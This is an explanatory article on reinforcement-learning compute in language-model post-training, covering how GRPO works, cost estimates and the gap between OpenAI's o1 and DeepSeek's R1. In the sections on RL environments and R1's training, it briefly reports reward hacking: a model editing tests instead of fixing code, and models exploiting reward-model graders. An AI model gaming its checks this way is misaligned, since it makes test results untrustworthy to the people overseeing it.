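# Reinforcement-learning compute and the gaps between AI developers

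## How reinforcement-learning post-training works and how gaps are measured

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by letting it attempt tasks and rewarding it when it succeeds. Since late 2024, the companies that build large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, have rapidly expanded its use to improve their models at mathematics, programming and other work whose results a computer can check. The training uses a great deal of computing power, and some companies have far more of it than others, so heavier spending might widen the gaps between them. It might also do little for the leader if returns fall off quickly or if rivals can learn cheaply from what the leader has built. Telling these cases apart requires knowing how the training works, what it costs and what counts as a gap.

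### From pretraining to reinforcement learning

A language model uses billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word) in a text. In pretraining, the first and usually the largest stage, developers run the model over trillions of tokens of web pages, academic papers and code, and adjust the parameters to raise the probability the model gives to the actual next token. The resulting base model has many facts and skills, but it may continue a question with more questions instead of answering it, since text often continues that way.

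Everything after that is post-training. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model still predicts next tokens, but on a much smaller collection of questions with good answers, often with the reasoning written out. Reinforcement learning generally comes last. *Olmo 3* (2025), in which the Allen Institute for AI publicly documents the whole development of a model family, shows how long each stage can take. The 32-billion-parameter reasoning model took about 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 H100s, which are Nvidia GPUs, the kind of chip used for most AI training. Pretraining and two short follow-up stages took about 47 of those days, and post-training took the other nine, including about five for the final reinforcement-learning runs. The institute then continued its best run for another 21 days on 224 GPUs and released the improved model as Olmo 3.1.

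In reinforcement learning, a model learns from text it writes itself, whereas in supervised fine-tuning it imitates existing text. Each complete attempt at a task, called a rollout, receives a score, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. The score comes from a verifiable reward, an automatic check in which a program compares the final answer with the known one or runs the model's code against a set of tests. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) used a very strict version to train small models on chess puzzles. A model received 1 if every move matched the solution and 0 otherwise.

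The tasks, the tools the model may use and the checker together make up an RL environment. Good ones are hard to build. In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning*, Patel and AJ (2025) report that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes edited the tests instead of fixing the code that failed them. They also note that developers can extend RL to tasks that no program can check, such as writing or strategy, by having a second model grade the work against a rubric, though such training is more volatile.

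Developers apply reinforcement learning to a language model that has already been pretrained. Shen and colleagues explain that a model with random parameters would almost never produce a correct answer, so there would be nothing to reward. The base model sets the starting score and affects how much each unit of RL compute can improve it. After enough RL training, the model writes out a long chain of thought before it answers, and people call it a reasoning model.

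### One step of GRPO

*RL Systems Mind the Gap* (Chen, Cheang and Patel, 2026) reports that most open-weight developers, which let anyone download their models, use some variant of Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The Chinese developer DeepSeek introduced GRPO in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). An older method, Proximal Policy Optimization, trains a second model of similar size to estimate how well an answer will score, then compares the actual score with that estimate. GRPO saves a lot of memory by dropping the second model. Instead, the model being trained answers the same question several times, and each answer's score is compared with the others.

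Suppose the question is 17 × 23 and the model writes four answers. The first ends in 391, which is right, and the other three are wrong. The checker returns the rewards 1, 0, 0, 0. Their mean is 0.25, and subtracting it leaves 0.75 for the right answer and −0.25 for each wrong one. The standard deviation of the four rewards is the square root of 0.1875, about 0.433. Dividing by it gives about 1.73 for the right answer and −0.58 for each of the other three. These numbers are the advantages:

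advantage of an answer = (its reward − the group's mean reward) ÷ the standard deviation of the group's rewards

The training software then adjusts the parameters to make every token of the first answer somewhat more probable and every token of the other three somewhat less so, in proportion to the advantage. All tokens of an answer share one advantage, so if the right answer contained a blunder that the model later corrected, training reinforces the blunder too. Such errors average out only over many rollouts. To limit the adjustments, DeepSeek's version stops crediting a change in a token's probability once the change passes a set fraction, and it penalises the model for drifting too far from a reference copy. The model then answers the next batch of questions with the adjusted parameters, and the cycle repeats. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 answers per question.

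If all four answers are right, or all four wrong, each reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. Chen and colleagues ran into this when they trained GLM-5, a large open-weight model, on programming tasks. For an average of 55 percent of the problems, every attempt succeeded, and the model's average reward stayed flat. To compete, a developer therefore needs both chips and a supply of tasks that its current model solves some of the time, and it has to replace those tasks as the model improves.

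Dividing by the standard deviation also gives more weight to groups in which nearly all the answers are right or nearly all are wrong. If one answer in sixteen is right, its advantage rises to about 3.9. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) treats this as a bias, but removing the division gives less weight to hard questions that the model has only just begun to solve.

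However the weights are set, reinforcement learning provides little information per token. In pretraining every token comes with a right answer, but a long rollout may end in a single pass or fail, which carries at most one bit of information. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, estimates that tasks at the edge of what leading systems can do take more than a million tokens per attempt, which works out at less than one bit per million tokens. Bits are a poor measure of value, since one bit about whether a program works may be worth more than many about the wording of a web page. But the low rate explains why reinforcement learning needs so much generated text.

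### Counting RL compute

The unit for training compute is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. Generating a token takes about 2 FLOP per active parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Many models are mixtures of experts, in which only a fraction of the parameters are active for any one token. Training on a token takes about 6 FLOP per active parameter: 2 to run the model forward over the token and 4 to work backward and find how each parameter should change. A token that the model both generates and trains on therefore takes about 8. *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (2026) uses this count. Pretraining takes about 6 because it involves no generation.

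A hypothetical model has 30 billion active parameters. Its developer runs 5,000 steps of reinforcement learning, with 500 questions per step, 16 answers per question and 10,000 tokens per answer. That makes 40 million rollouts and 400 billion tokens. At 8 FLOP per parameter per token, the run takes 9.6 × 10²² FLOP. Pretraining the same model on 10 trillion tokens would take 1.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so the reinforcement learning adds about 5 percent to the pretraining compute.

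The rule of 8 is approximate. On long texts, the model also does extra computation to process the text it has already generated. The research group Epoch AI estimated that for DeepSeek's V3 model, this roughly doubled the computation needed for generation at a length of 4,000 tokens. Developers also discard some rollouts after generating them. One of the runs by Chen and colleagues discarded 60 percent, mostly because the system started more attempts than it needed and dropped the slow ones.

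To get from FLOP to money one needs the speed of the chip, the share of that speed that the job really uses (its utilisation) and the price of an hour. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, use this formula:

cost = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second × utilisation × 3,600) × price per GPU-hour

Denain and Wu assume that an H800, the Nvidia chip that many Chinese developers have used, has a peak speed of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second and costs $1.50 to $3.00 per hour. At 10 percent utilisation and $2 per hour, the invented run takes about 270,000 GPU-hours and costs about $540,000. Utilisation is the weakest part of this estimate. Denain and Wu assume 15 to 35 percent for pretraining and 5 to 20 percent for reinforcement learning, but in their appendix they give 1 to 10 percent for reinforcement learning. Even if utilisation stays between 5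 and 20 percent, the cost of the same run varies from about $200,000 to $1.6 million across their range of prices.

Low utilisation also makes reinforcement learning larger relative to pretraining in GPU-hours than in FLOP. If pretraining runs at 25 percent utilisation and reinforcement learning at 10, the invented developer's 5 percent of pretraining FLOP becomes 13 percent of pretraining GPU-hours. Any published share therefore needs its unit and assumptions. Estimates for the reinforcement learning behind DeepSeek's R1 range from under 4 percent to about 20 percent of pretraining.

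### What published figures leave out

Most published figures cover only the final run that produced the released model. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) says so more plainly than most. Its table of GPU-hours lists 763 for reinforcement learning and roughly 25,000 for the largest stage of further pretraining, and the paper states that the table excludes tests, discarded runs, retries and ablations (experiments that remove one ingredient to see what it contributed).

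These omissions can be larger than the figure itself. Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, added up all the GPU time behind both sizes of Olmo 3. The final runs used about 1.5 million of the 8.3 million GPU-hours. Experiments and failed runs made up the other 82 percent, and 91 to 93 percent within reinforcement learning. The Allen Institute for AI had priced the 56 days of training for its larger reasoning model at $2.75 million, assuming $2 per GPU-hour. At the same rate, the 8.3 million hours would cost nearly $17 million. That total excludes salaries and the 4.9 million hours the institute spent generating training data on a different type of chip.

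Companies show the same pattern at larger scale. Denain and Wu compared spending on final runs with total spending on research and development compute, using stock-market filings for two Chinese developers and an earlier estimate for OpenAI. Final runs made up about 10 percent of that spending at OpenAI, 12 percent at Z.ai and 23 percent at MiniMax. These figures have wide error bars and measure shares of money rather than FLOP. But if most of the money is spent finding out what works, a follower who can learn the answer from the leader may avoid much of that expense, and a comparison of final runs will not show the saving.

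### Why generating text takes most of the time

Generation usually takes much longer than training, although it requires only 2 FLOP per parameter, compared with 6 for training. *Accelerating Long-Tail Generation in Synchronous RLHF Training via Adaptive Tensor Parallelism* (2026) reports tests in which generation took between 64 and 82 percent of each training cycle, and the share grew with the permitted length of the answers. For the larger Olmo 3 reasoning model, Morrison and colleagues found that generating a batch took about eight times as long as training on it. The GPUs assigned to training were idle about three quarters of the time, and generation used 87 percent of the energy that went into the model's preference tuning and reinforcement learning.

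The cause is how chips handle memory. During training the whole text already exists, so a GPU can process thousands of tokens together, and each parameter it fetches from memory serves all of them. During generation each token depends on the one before it, so the GPU has to fetch every active parameter again for each token. According to a commenter on the forum post *10x more training compute = 5x greater task length (kind of)*, Nvidia's H200 reads 4.8 trillion bytes per second from memory and performs about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. At those speeds, reading the invented model's 30 billion parameters, at two bytes each, takes 12.5 milliseconds, while the arithmetic for one token takes 0.06 milliseconds. A GPU generating a single answer would therefore spend more than 99 percent of its time waiting for data.

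The obvious remedy is to generate many answers at once, so that the GPU can use each parameter it fetches for all of them. In this example, about 200 simultaneous answers would balance reading and arithmetic if the GPU had to read only parameters. But it must also read a key-value cache for each answer, a record of the tokens so far that saves recomputing them. This cache grows with the answer, and the GPU reads it again for every new token. According to *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026), the cache limits generation speed more than the size of the model does. It also fills the memory, which limits how many rollouts can run at the same time. Both limits affect reasoning models most because their answers are long.

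Larger batches help up to a point. In a Tencent study, *When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) quadrupled the batch on fixed hardware and generated text 2.29 times as fast. But when they doubled the batch in a GRPO run without changing the learning rate (the size of each adjustment), the model needed 67 percent more samples to reach the same score, and the run took longer overall. After they retuned the rate, larger batches cut the time to reach that score by up to 29 percent.

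Uneven answer lengths also waste time. A few rollouts in each batch run far longer than the rest, and the GPUs that finish early sit idle until the last one ends. Many developers now let training continue while slow rollouts are still running, although the model then learns from answers generated by a slightly outdated version of itself. This keeps the training GPUs busier, but *TAILROLL* (2026) still measured idle time among the GPUs that generate answers. Chen and colleagues also allowed this overlap, and in one run they gave generation three times as many GPUs as training. The training GPUs still spent 30 percent of that run waiting, and 74 percent of another.

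Memory size and speed therefore matter more when choosing chips for reinforcement learning than for pretraining, and peak arithmetic speed matters less. Patel and AJ noted in 2025 that the H20, an Nvidia chip that fell under American export restrictions, generated text better than the more powerful H100. Rollouts can also come from several data centres, including from GPUs that serve customers by day and have spare capacity at night, whereas pretraining needs tens of thousands of GPUs working in close coordination at one site. Because software determines how many rollouts a given chip produces, two developers with the same nominal computing power can do quite different amounts of reinforcement learning.

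### Three measures of a gap

The score gap is the difference between two developers' best scores on the same test at the same date. The lag is the time between the leader reaching a score and the follower reaching it. The compute ratio is one developer's compute divided by the other's.

A reasoning model scores higher when it may write more tokens before answering, so a fair score gap compares models at similar inference compute, the computation used to run a model after training. Test scores also have a ceiling, which can be below 100%. Patel and AJ mention that GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, has errors in its answer key that make a perfect score unattainable. The compute ratio depends on what one counts. The figures that Denain and Wu collected imply that OpenAI spent about 35 times as much as MiniMax on all research and development compute, but only about 15 times as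 much on final training runs (including pretraining, and for periods that only partly overlap).

The measures can also move in opposite directions, because scores do not rise in proportion to compute. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, found that the pass rate, the share of single attempts that succeed, follows an S-shaped curve as RL compute grows:

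score = R₀ + (A − R₀) ÷ (1 + (M ÷ C)ᴮ)

Here C is RL compute, and R₀ is the score before reinforcement learning. A is the ceiling that the score approaches as compute increases. M is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve climbs.

Two hypothetical developers are on the same curve, which has a starting score of 20, a ceiling of 80, M equal to one unit of compute and B equal to 1. The leader passed a score of 30 in month 6 and 70 in month 16.

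| | Month 12 | Month 24 |
|---|---|---|
| Leader's RL compute | 1 unit | 60 units |
| Follower's RL compute | 0.2 units | 5 units |
| Leader's score | 50 | 79 |
| Follower's score | 30 | 70 |
| Compute ratio | 5 | 12 |
| Score gap | 20 points | 9 points |
| Lag | 6 months | 8 months |

The follower has closed more than half of the score gap in a year, but it has fallen further behind in compute and in time over the same period. The leader's score is now so near the ceiling that another tenfold increase in compute would raise it by less than one point.

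The score gap can also grow while the compute ratio shrinks. Shen and colleagues observe that, well below the ceiling, each tenfold increase in RL compute adds roughly the same number of points. In their experiments, models with more pretraining gained more points from each increase. Their models were small and most of them played chess, so the size of the effect may well differ in the largest systems. Suppose two developers both score 40 after one unit of RL compute, and each tenfold increase then adds 10 points for the leader but only 5 for the follower, which has a weaker base model. When the leader has used 10 units and the follower 1, the compute ratio is 10 and the score gap is 10 points. When the leader has used 1,000 units and the follower 250, the ratio has fallen to 4, but the scores are 70 and 52, a gap of 18 points.

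## OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1

On 12 September 2024, OpenAI released o1-preview, the model that made the term "reasoning model" popular. On 20 January 2025, the Chinese developer DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that came close to o1 on most of the tests for which both companies published scores. Investors sold technology shares, fearing that low-cost models would threaten leaders such as Nvidia, as CTV News recalled in *China's DeepSeek says its hit AI model cost just US$294,000 to train*. Judging how far DeepSeek had caught up, and why, requires knowing, among other things, what each model cost, but OpenAI published very little about o1.

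### What OpenAI disclosed and withheld

OpenAI, in *Learning to reason with LLMs*, attributed o1's abilities to large-scale reinforcement learning that trained the model to use its chain of thought productively. It reported that o1 kept improving with more reinforcement learning and with more time to think before answering. OpenAI added, in a passage Willison quotes in *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*, that the constraints on scaling this approach differ substantially from those on pretraining. Competitors therefore learned on the day OpenAI announced o1 that the method worked and could be scaled further.

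OpenAI released only an early version, o1-preview, that September. The headline scores came from a stronger o1 that was not yet available. *OpenAI Forges Chains of Thought*, a news summary from DeepLearning.AI, lists 74 percent for o1 on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics exam for strong American high-school students. It also lists a rating of 1,673 on the programming-contest site Codeforces, with ten submissions allowed per problem. That rating put o1 in the 89th percentile of competitors, while o1-preview was in the 62nd. The preview was still much better at mathematics than GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model until then. Epoch AI's *o1-preview*, a page of test results, lists 31 percent for the preview on a mock AIME and 6 percent for GPT-4o. On GPQA Diamond, a subset of the GPQA science questions, the preview scored only one point more than GPT-4o.

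OpenAI did not publish o1's RL compute or parameter count. Epoch AI thinks o1 is probably larger than R1, because it costs much more to run, but could not work out its RL compute. OpenAI also kept o1's chains of thought secret, which made commercial sense because a competitor can turn a base model into a competent reasoner by fine-tuning it on a limited number of them.

### DeepSeek-V3, the base model

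DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and described it in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). V3 is a mixture of experts with 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token. DeepSeek pretrained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, which comes to 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP at 6 FLOP per active parameter per token. Pretraining took 2.664 million GPU-hours on a cluster of 2,048 H800s, or just under two months. Extending the length of text the model can handle took another 119,000 GPU-hours, and post-training took 5,000. At an assumed rent of $2 per GPU-hour, the total cost is $5.576 million. DeepSeek notes that this excludes earlier research and experiments on architectures, algorithms and data.

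Some readers suspected DeepSeek of hiding its real costs. Ege Erdil of Epoch AI checked the figures against the model's size and found them, if anything, high. They imply that the chips ran at about 23 percent of their peak speed, an unspectacular rate. The model's performance for this amount of compute is more striking. Meta's Llama 3 70B used about twice as much compute and scored well below V3, a difference Erdil attributes mainly to V3's better architecture.

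*Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) traces V3's mixture-of-experts design to Google's translation models of 2020 and to a paper that DeepSeek published in January 2024. DeepSeek had already introduced its method for shrinking the key-value cache with V2, V3's predecessor.

V3 has a base model and a chat model, and DeepSeek trained R1 from the base model. The chat model learned some of its reasoning from the outputs of an R1-series model during post-training, so DeepSeek had a working reasoning model before it released V3 in December.

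### R1-Zero: reinforcement learning alone

In January 2025 DeepSeek released two reasoning models, R1-Zero and R1. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes how they were trained. In September 2025 *Nature* published a peer-reviewed version, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), and DeepSeek disclosed the training costs with it for the first time.

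DeepSeek trained R1-Zero without the usual supervised fine-tuning, on the theory that human examples might keep the model from finding better ways to reason. It prompted the model only to give a reasoning process followed by an answer, each between its own markers. A rule-based checker gave one reward for a correct answer and another for following the format. DeepSeek did not use a second neural network to grade the reasoning, because models tend to learn to exploit such graders during long training.

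The reasoning tasks were about 26,000 mathematics questions, 17,000 programming-contest problems, 22,000 multiple-choice science questions, 15,000 logic puzzles and some software bugs to fix. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because a program cannot easily check them. At each of the 10,400 training steps, the model answered 32 questions 16 times each, and GRPO adjusted its parameters using the 512 answers.

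Over the run, the pass rate on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent. When DeepSeek took the most common of several answers to each question, the score was 86.7 percent. Accuracy improved most on the hardest problems, rising from about 55 to 90 percent on the top difficulty level of MATH, a set of competition problems. The answers also grew steadily longer, although nothing in the reward favoured length. Words such as "wait" and "mistake" became five to seven times as frequent as the model began to check its own work.

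After 8,200 steps, DeepSeek doubled the maximum length of an answer to 65,536 tokens, and both the score and the average length jumped. Some of the final score therefore comes from more inference compute. The first version of the paper probably described the model before this change, because Erdil read about 8,000 steps from its charts, and ARC Prize, in *An Analysis of DeepSeek's R1-Zero and R1* (2025), quoted an AIME score of 71 percent for R1-Zero.

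R1-Zero was a poor product. It mixed Chinese and English within one chain of thought, and its answers were hard to read. On IF-Eval, which tests whether a model follows instructions about format, it scored 46.6 percent, while the V3 chat model scored 86.1 percent.

### What R1's further stages added

To make a more usable model, DeepSeek went back to the V3 base model and trained it in four stages. It first fine-tuned the model on several thousand readable chains of thought. To make these, it selected correct R1-Zero answers, had human annotators rewrite some in a conversational style, and used a language model to rewrite more in the same way. In the second stage, it used reinforcement learning much like R1-Zero's, with an extra reward for staying in one language.

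For the third stage, DeepSeek had the resulting model answer many questions and kept about 600,000 correct answers. It added 200,000 examples of other tasks, such as writing, factual questions and translation, and fine-tuned the V3 base model on both sets. The last stage was another 1,700 steps of reinforcement learning. In the final 400 steps, reward models trained to predict human preferences also graded the answers. DeepSeek kept this part short because training longer with these reward models led the model to exploit them.

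| Test | R1-Zero | First fine-tuning | First RL stage | Second fine-tuning | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (%) | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| GPQA Diamond (%) | 75.8 | 66.1 | 70.7 | 71.2 | 71.5 |
| Codeforces (rating) | 1,444 | 1,534 | 1,687 | 1,746 | 2,029 |
| Aider-Polyglot, code editing (%) | 12.2 | 6.7 | 25.6 | 44.8 | 53.3 |
| IF-Eval (%) | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 78.1 | 83.3 |

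Training on the readable examples lowered the model's AIME score by 19 points, and the next two stages reversed that loss. After all four stages, R1 scored only 2 points higher than R1-Zero on that exam and 4 points lower on GPQA Diamond. It improved far more in programming and in following instructions. So for mathematics and science questions, reinforcement learning on the base model had already achieved nearly all of the improvement.

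### Scores and lag

DeepSeek compared R1 with the 17 December 2024 version of o1. It had trouble accessing that model from mainland China, so it took o1's scores from official reports.

| Test | V3 (chat) | R1-Zero | R1 | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (%) | 39.2 | 77.9 | 79.8 | 79.2 |
| MATH-500 (%) | 90.2 | 95.9 | 97.3 | 96.4 |
| GPQA Diamond (%) | 59.1 | 75.8 | 71.5 | 75.7 |
| LiveCodeBench, contest problems (%) | 36.2 | 50.0 | 65.9 | 63.4 |
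| Codeforces (rating) | 1,134 | 1,444 | 2,029 | 2,061 |
| SWE-bench Verified, bug fixing (%) | 42.0 | 43.2 | 49.2 | 48.9 |
| Aider-Polyglot (%) | 49.6 | 12.2 | 53.3 | 61.7 |
| SimpleQA, short factual questions (%) | 24.9 | 30.3 | 30.1 | 47.0 |

R1 matched o1 in mathematics and nearly matched it in contest programming. On GPQA Diamond, R1 trailed o1 by 4 points, but DeepSeek's R1-Zero equalled o1. OpenAI's model had large leads in code editing, by 8 points, and in factual recall, by 17 points on SimpleQA. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards does not add many facts to a model, so the SimpleQA gap probably comes from a difference between the base models. R1 also matched o1 on bug fixing, but it scored only 7 points higher than V3. DeepSeek said it had used little reinforcement learning on those tasks because they take so long to check.

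Erdil expected o1 to be somewhat better than R1 overall because developers choose which scores to publish about their own models. Two outside checks gave different results. In one of them, Chatbot Arena, where people vote between anonymous answers, R1 shared first place with o1 and a Google model on 24 January 2025, after an adjustment for style.

On ARC-AGI-1, a set of abstract puzzles meant to be unlike anything in the training data, o1 was clearly ahead. ARC Prize, which runs the test, also recorded the average tokens and cost per task:

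| Model | Score (%) | Tokens per task | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 14 | 11,000 | $0.11 |
| R1 | 15.8 | 6,000 | $0.06 |
| o1, low effort | 20.5 | 7,000 | $0.43 |
| o1, medium effort | 31 | 13,000 | $0.79 |
| o1, high effort | 35 | 22,000 | $1.31 |

At about the same number of tokens, o1 beat R1 by 5 points and R1-Zero by 17. At its highest setting, o1 scored more than twice as high as either. These puzzles resemble neither the AIME nor programming contests, so the result suggests that R1's reasoning carried over less well to unfamiliar problems. OpenAI had previewed o1's successor, o3, in December 2024. In its cheaper mode, o3 scored 75.7 percent but used more than fifty times as many tokens per task as R1.

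DeepSeek also tested both models on the 2025 AIME, which took place after R1's training. o1 averaged 12.0 correct answers out of 15, and R1 averaged 11.3. The small difference makes it unlikely that R1's 2024 score came mainly from having seen the questions before.

The lag depends on which score is used. R1 came out 130 days after OpenAI announced that o1 had scored 74 percent on the AIME, which R1 matched, but only 34 days after the December version of o1, whose 79.2 percent it also matched. R1 was still clearly behind o1 on Aider-Polyglot, SimpleQA and ARC-AGI-1, so the lag there was still growing. Release dates are also only a rough guide to when each company had the ability, because OpenAI had reportedly worked on reasoning models since 2023 and DeepSeek had an R1-series model before R1's January release. Erdil instead compared V3 with the base models of the leading American developers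 and judged DeepSeek to be about six months behind.

### What the reinforcement learning cost

When R1 came out, DeepSeek had not said what its reinforcement learning cost. Erdil estimated R1-Zero's RL compute with this formula:

RL compute = steps × questions per step × answers per question × tokens per answer × active parameters × 8

Erdil's 8 consists of 4 FLOP for generating each token and 4 for the backward pass in training. The first figure is twice the usual count because V3 does extra computation on long texts. He took 8,000 steps and an average answer length of 4,000 tokens from the paper's charts. The paper did not give the number of questions or answers per step, so he borrowed 1,024 and 64 from DeepSeek's earlier work and warned that this was the weakest part of the estimate. The later version of the paper gives 32 questions and 16 answers.

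| | First estimate | Disclosed settings |
|---|---|---|
| Steps | 8,000 | 10,400 |
| Questions × answers per step | 1,024 × 64 | 32 × 16 |
| Rollouts | 524 million | 5.3 million |
| Tokens per answer | 4,000 | 4,000 to 8,000 (assumed) |
| Total tokens | 2.1 trillion | 21 to 43 billion |
| RL compute (FLOP) | 6 × 10²³ | 0.6 to 1.3 × 10²² |
| Share of pretraining FLOP | about 20% | 0.2 to 0.4% |
| GPU-hours | about 490,000 (implied) | 101,000 |
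| Share of pretraining GPU-hours | 18% | 3.8% |
| Cost at $2 per GPU-hour | about $1 million | $202,000 |

The first estimate used about 100 times too many rollouts. DeepSeek has not published the average answer length over the whole run, so the right-hand column uses an assumed range. But even if every answer had reached the maximum length, the total would be 0.21 trillion tokens, a tenth of the first estimate.

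The estimate was much closer in dollars than in FLOP because it contained a second error in the opposite direction. Erdil assumed that reinforcement learning would use the chips about as well as pretraining, at 23 percent of peak speed. DeepSeek ran 512 H800s for about 198 hours. At the peak speed Erdil used for this chip, they could have performed 5.5 × 10²³ FLOP, but the disclosed settings imply only 1 to 2.5 percent of that. So the run did far less arithmetic than Erdil thought, but each unit of arithmetic took ten to twenty times as much GPU time as he had assumed. This is why R1-Zero's reinforcement learning was well under 1 percent of pretraining in FLOP but almost 4 percent in GPU-hours, which better reflect what DeepSeek had to pay.

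Training R1 itself took another 41,000 GPU-hours, and creating its fine-tuning data took 5,000. Including R1-Zero, the total was 147,000 GPU-hours, or $294,000, about 5.5 percent of V3's pretraining. This excludes DeepSeek's preparatory experiments, which used a 30-billion-parameter model on older A100 chips.

### Total compute and the "$6 million" model

In *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Epoch AI estimates that training took 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP in total for R1 and 4 × 10²⁵ for o1, a ratio of 10. The o1 figure is a speculative guess that assumes OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o and that post-training added little compute. The R1 figure adds the first estimate of RL compute to V3's pretraining compute. Using the disclosed settings instead would lower it to about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP and raise the ratio to 12. Nearly all of this compute is pretraining. The ratio of the two models' RL compute, which matters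 more here, is unknown.

In early 2025 many people described R1 as a model that cost $6 million, and compared that figure with the hundreds of millions or billions that American companies were spending. The figure is V3's $5.576 million, rounded up. It covers V3's final training run at an assumed rental price for the GPUs, and excludes R1's reinforcement learning, salaries, experiments and earlier models.

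The September 2025 disclosure led to an even less suitable comparison. TechSpot's *In rare disclosure, DeepSeek claims R1 model training cost just $294K* contrasted that figure with a 2023 remark by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that training the company's foundation models had cost "much more" than $100 million. The ratio is at least 340, but it compares the cost of R1's extra training with the cost of training whole models. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* noted that the $294,000 comes on top of about $6 million for the base model.

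A like-for-like comparison would count the final training runs of both models, including those of their base models. R1's cost about $5.9 million. If OpenAI paid as much per FLOP as DeepSeek did for V3, Epoch AI's guess at o1's training compute would come to about $65 million, still about eleven times the cost of R1. Neither figure includes research. If final runs made up 12 to 23 percent of DeepSeek's research and development compute spending, as Denain and Wu found at Z.ai and MiniMax, R1 and its base model took roughly $25 million to $50 million of computing in total.

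### Why DeepSeek came so close

DeepSeek's experiments show how much the base model mattered. Guo and colleagues first tried reinforcement learning on models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters. These models began to repeat themselves as their answers grew longer, and their AIME scores did not meaningfully improve. The method worked well only with models of 32 billion parameters or more.

DeepSeek also trained Qwen2.5-32B, a smaller base model from the Chinese company Alibaba, for more than 10,000 steps with nearly the same settings as R1-Zero. It scored 47.0 percent on the 2024 AIME, against R1-Zero's 77.9, and 55.0 percent on GPQA Diamond, against 75.8. The comparison is imperfect because only R1-Zero got the longer answer limit. But R1-Zero's earlier AIME score of 71 percent, probably from before the limit changed, was already 24 points higher than Qwen's. Since the two runs used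 about the same number of rollouts, the better starting model accounted for a gap of more than 20 points.

Another 7-billion-parameter model, Qwen2-Math-7B, which Alibaba had specialised in mathematics, reached 22.3 percent on the AIME after about 10,000 steps, compared with 7.9 percent for Alibaba's own fine-tuned version. What the base model had learned in pretraining evidently mattered as well as its size, and V3's pretraining data contained a great deal of mathematics and code.

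V3's training data also contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, because people had posted them on the web. DeepSeek acknowledges that V3 may have picked up some ability from them indirectly, but denies adding such text on purpose. It is unclear how much this helped R1. Alibaba released Qwen2-Math-7B in August 2024, before anyone could have posted o1's answers online, and reinforcement learning still improved it a lot. Reinforcement learning therefore does not need examples of a leading model's reasoning, though V3 may have benefited from some.

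Efficient engineering helps explain how DeepSeek could afford such a base model. V3's architecture and low-precision arithmetic let the company train a model comparable to GPT-4o for under $6 million of computing. The reinforcement learning shows much less sign of unusual efficiency, since it used the chips at a low percentage of their peak speed. DeepSeek took several measures to speed up generation, and GRPO saved memory. But in a test on a small model, the older Proximal Policy Optimization did nearly as well as GRPO once DeepSeek had tuned it carefully. GRPO made training cheaper and simpler but had little effect on the quality of the result.

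R1's low price is weak evidence of efficiency. DeepSeek charged $2.20 per million output tokens for R1, while OpenAI charged $60 for o1. Erdil attributed most of the difference to OpenAI's profit margin, and his best guess was that DeepSeek still trailed the leading American developers in software efficiency.

DeepSeek also knew from September 2024 that large-scale reinforcement learning could produce a model like o1. Epoch AI compares such cases to the four-minute mile, because once one developer has shown that something is possible, others put serious effort into it. Several developers released reasoning models within months of o1, and Epoch AI mentions a rumour that Anthropic reproduced the method in about two weeks.

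However, the announcement of o1 at most encouraged DeepSeek, which had published GRPO months before and had run its experiments on Qwen2-Math-7B before o1 came out. OpenAI did not reveal how it trained o1, so DeepSeek had to work out the method itself. It tried rewarding individual steps of reasoning and using a tree search like the one in the Go program AlphaGo, and gave up on both. ARC Prize had guessed that OpenAI trained o1 on labelled intermediate steps, so outsiders did not know that rewarding only the final answer would be enough. The announcement may have persuaded DeepSeek to commit its largest model to this method.

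DeepSeek also needed enough chips for reinforcement learning, and it had them. R1-Zero trained for about eight days on a quarter as many GPUs as V3's pretraining cluster. Even if experiments accounted for more than 90 percent of the total, as they did in the reinforcement learning for Olmo 3, the total would be only $3 million to $4 million. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that month that spending on this stage was still small for every developer.

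Other models that seem to support this are poor evidence about o1. Nvidia used about 10²³ FLOP of reinforcement learning for Llama-Nemotron Ultra, less than 1 percent of the pretraining compute of its original base model, and Microsoft used less than 0.01 percent for Phi-4-reasoning. But both companies had first fine-tuned their models on the outputs of existing reasoning models, and the first developer to build a reasoning model had no such outputs to use.

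OpenAI's reinforcement-learning budget for o1 is unknown, which weakens the argument from small budgets. A hundred times R1-Zero's $202,000 would be about $20 million, which OpenAI could certainly have paid. But OpenAI reported that o1 was still improving with more reinforcement learning, so spending that much should have given o1 a clear lead in mathematics unless DeepSeek had a much better base model or recipe. Erdil judged that DeepSeek was somewhat behind on software, which makes such an advantage unlikely. OpenAI had therefore probably not yet spent very much on o1's reinforcement learning either.

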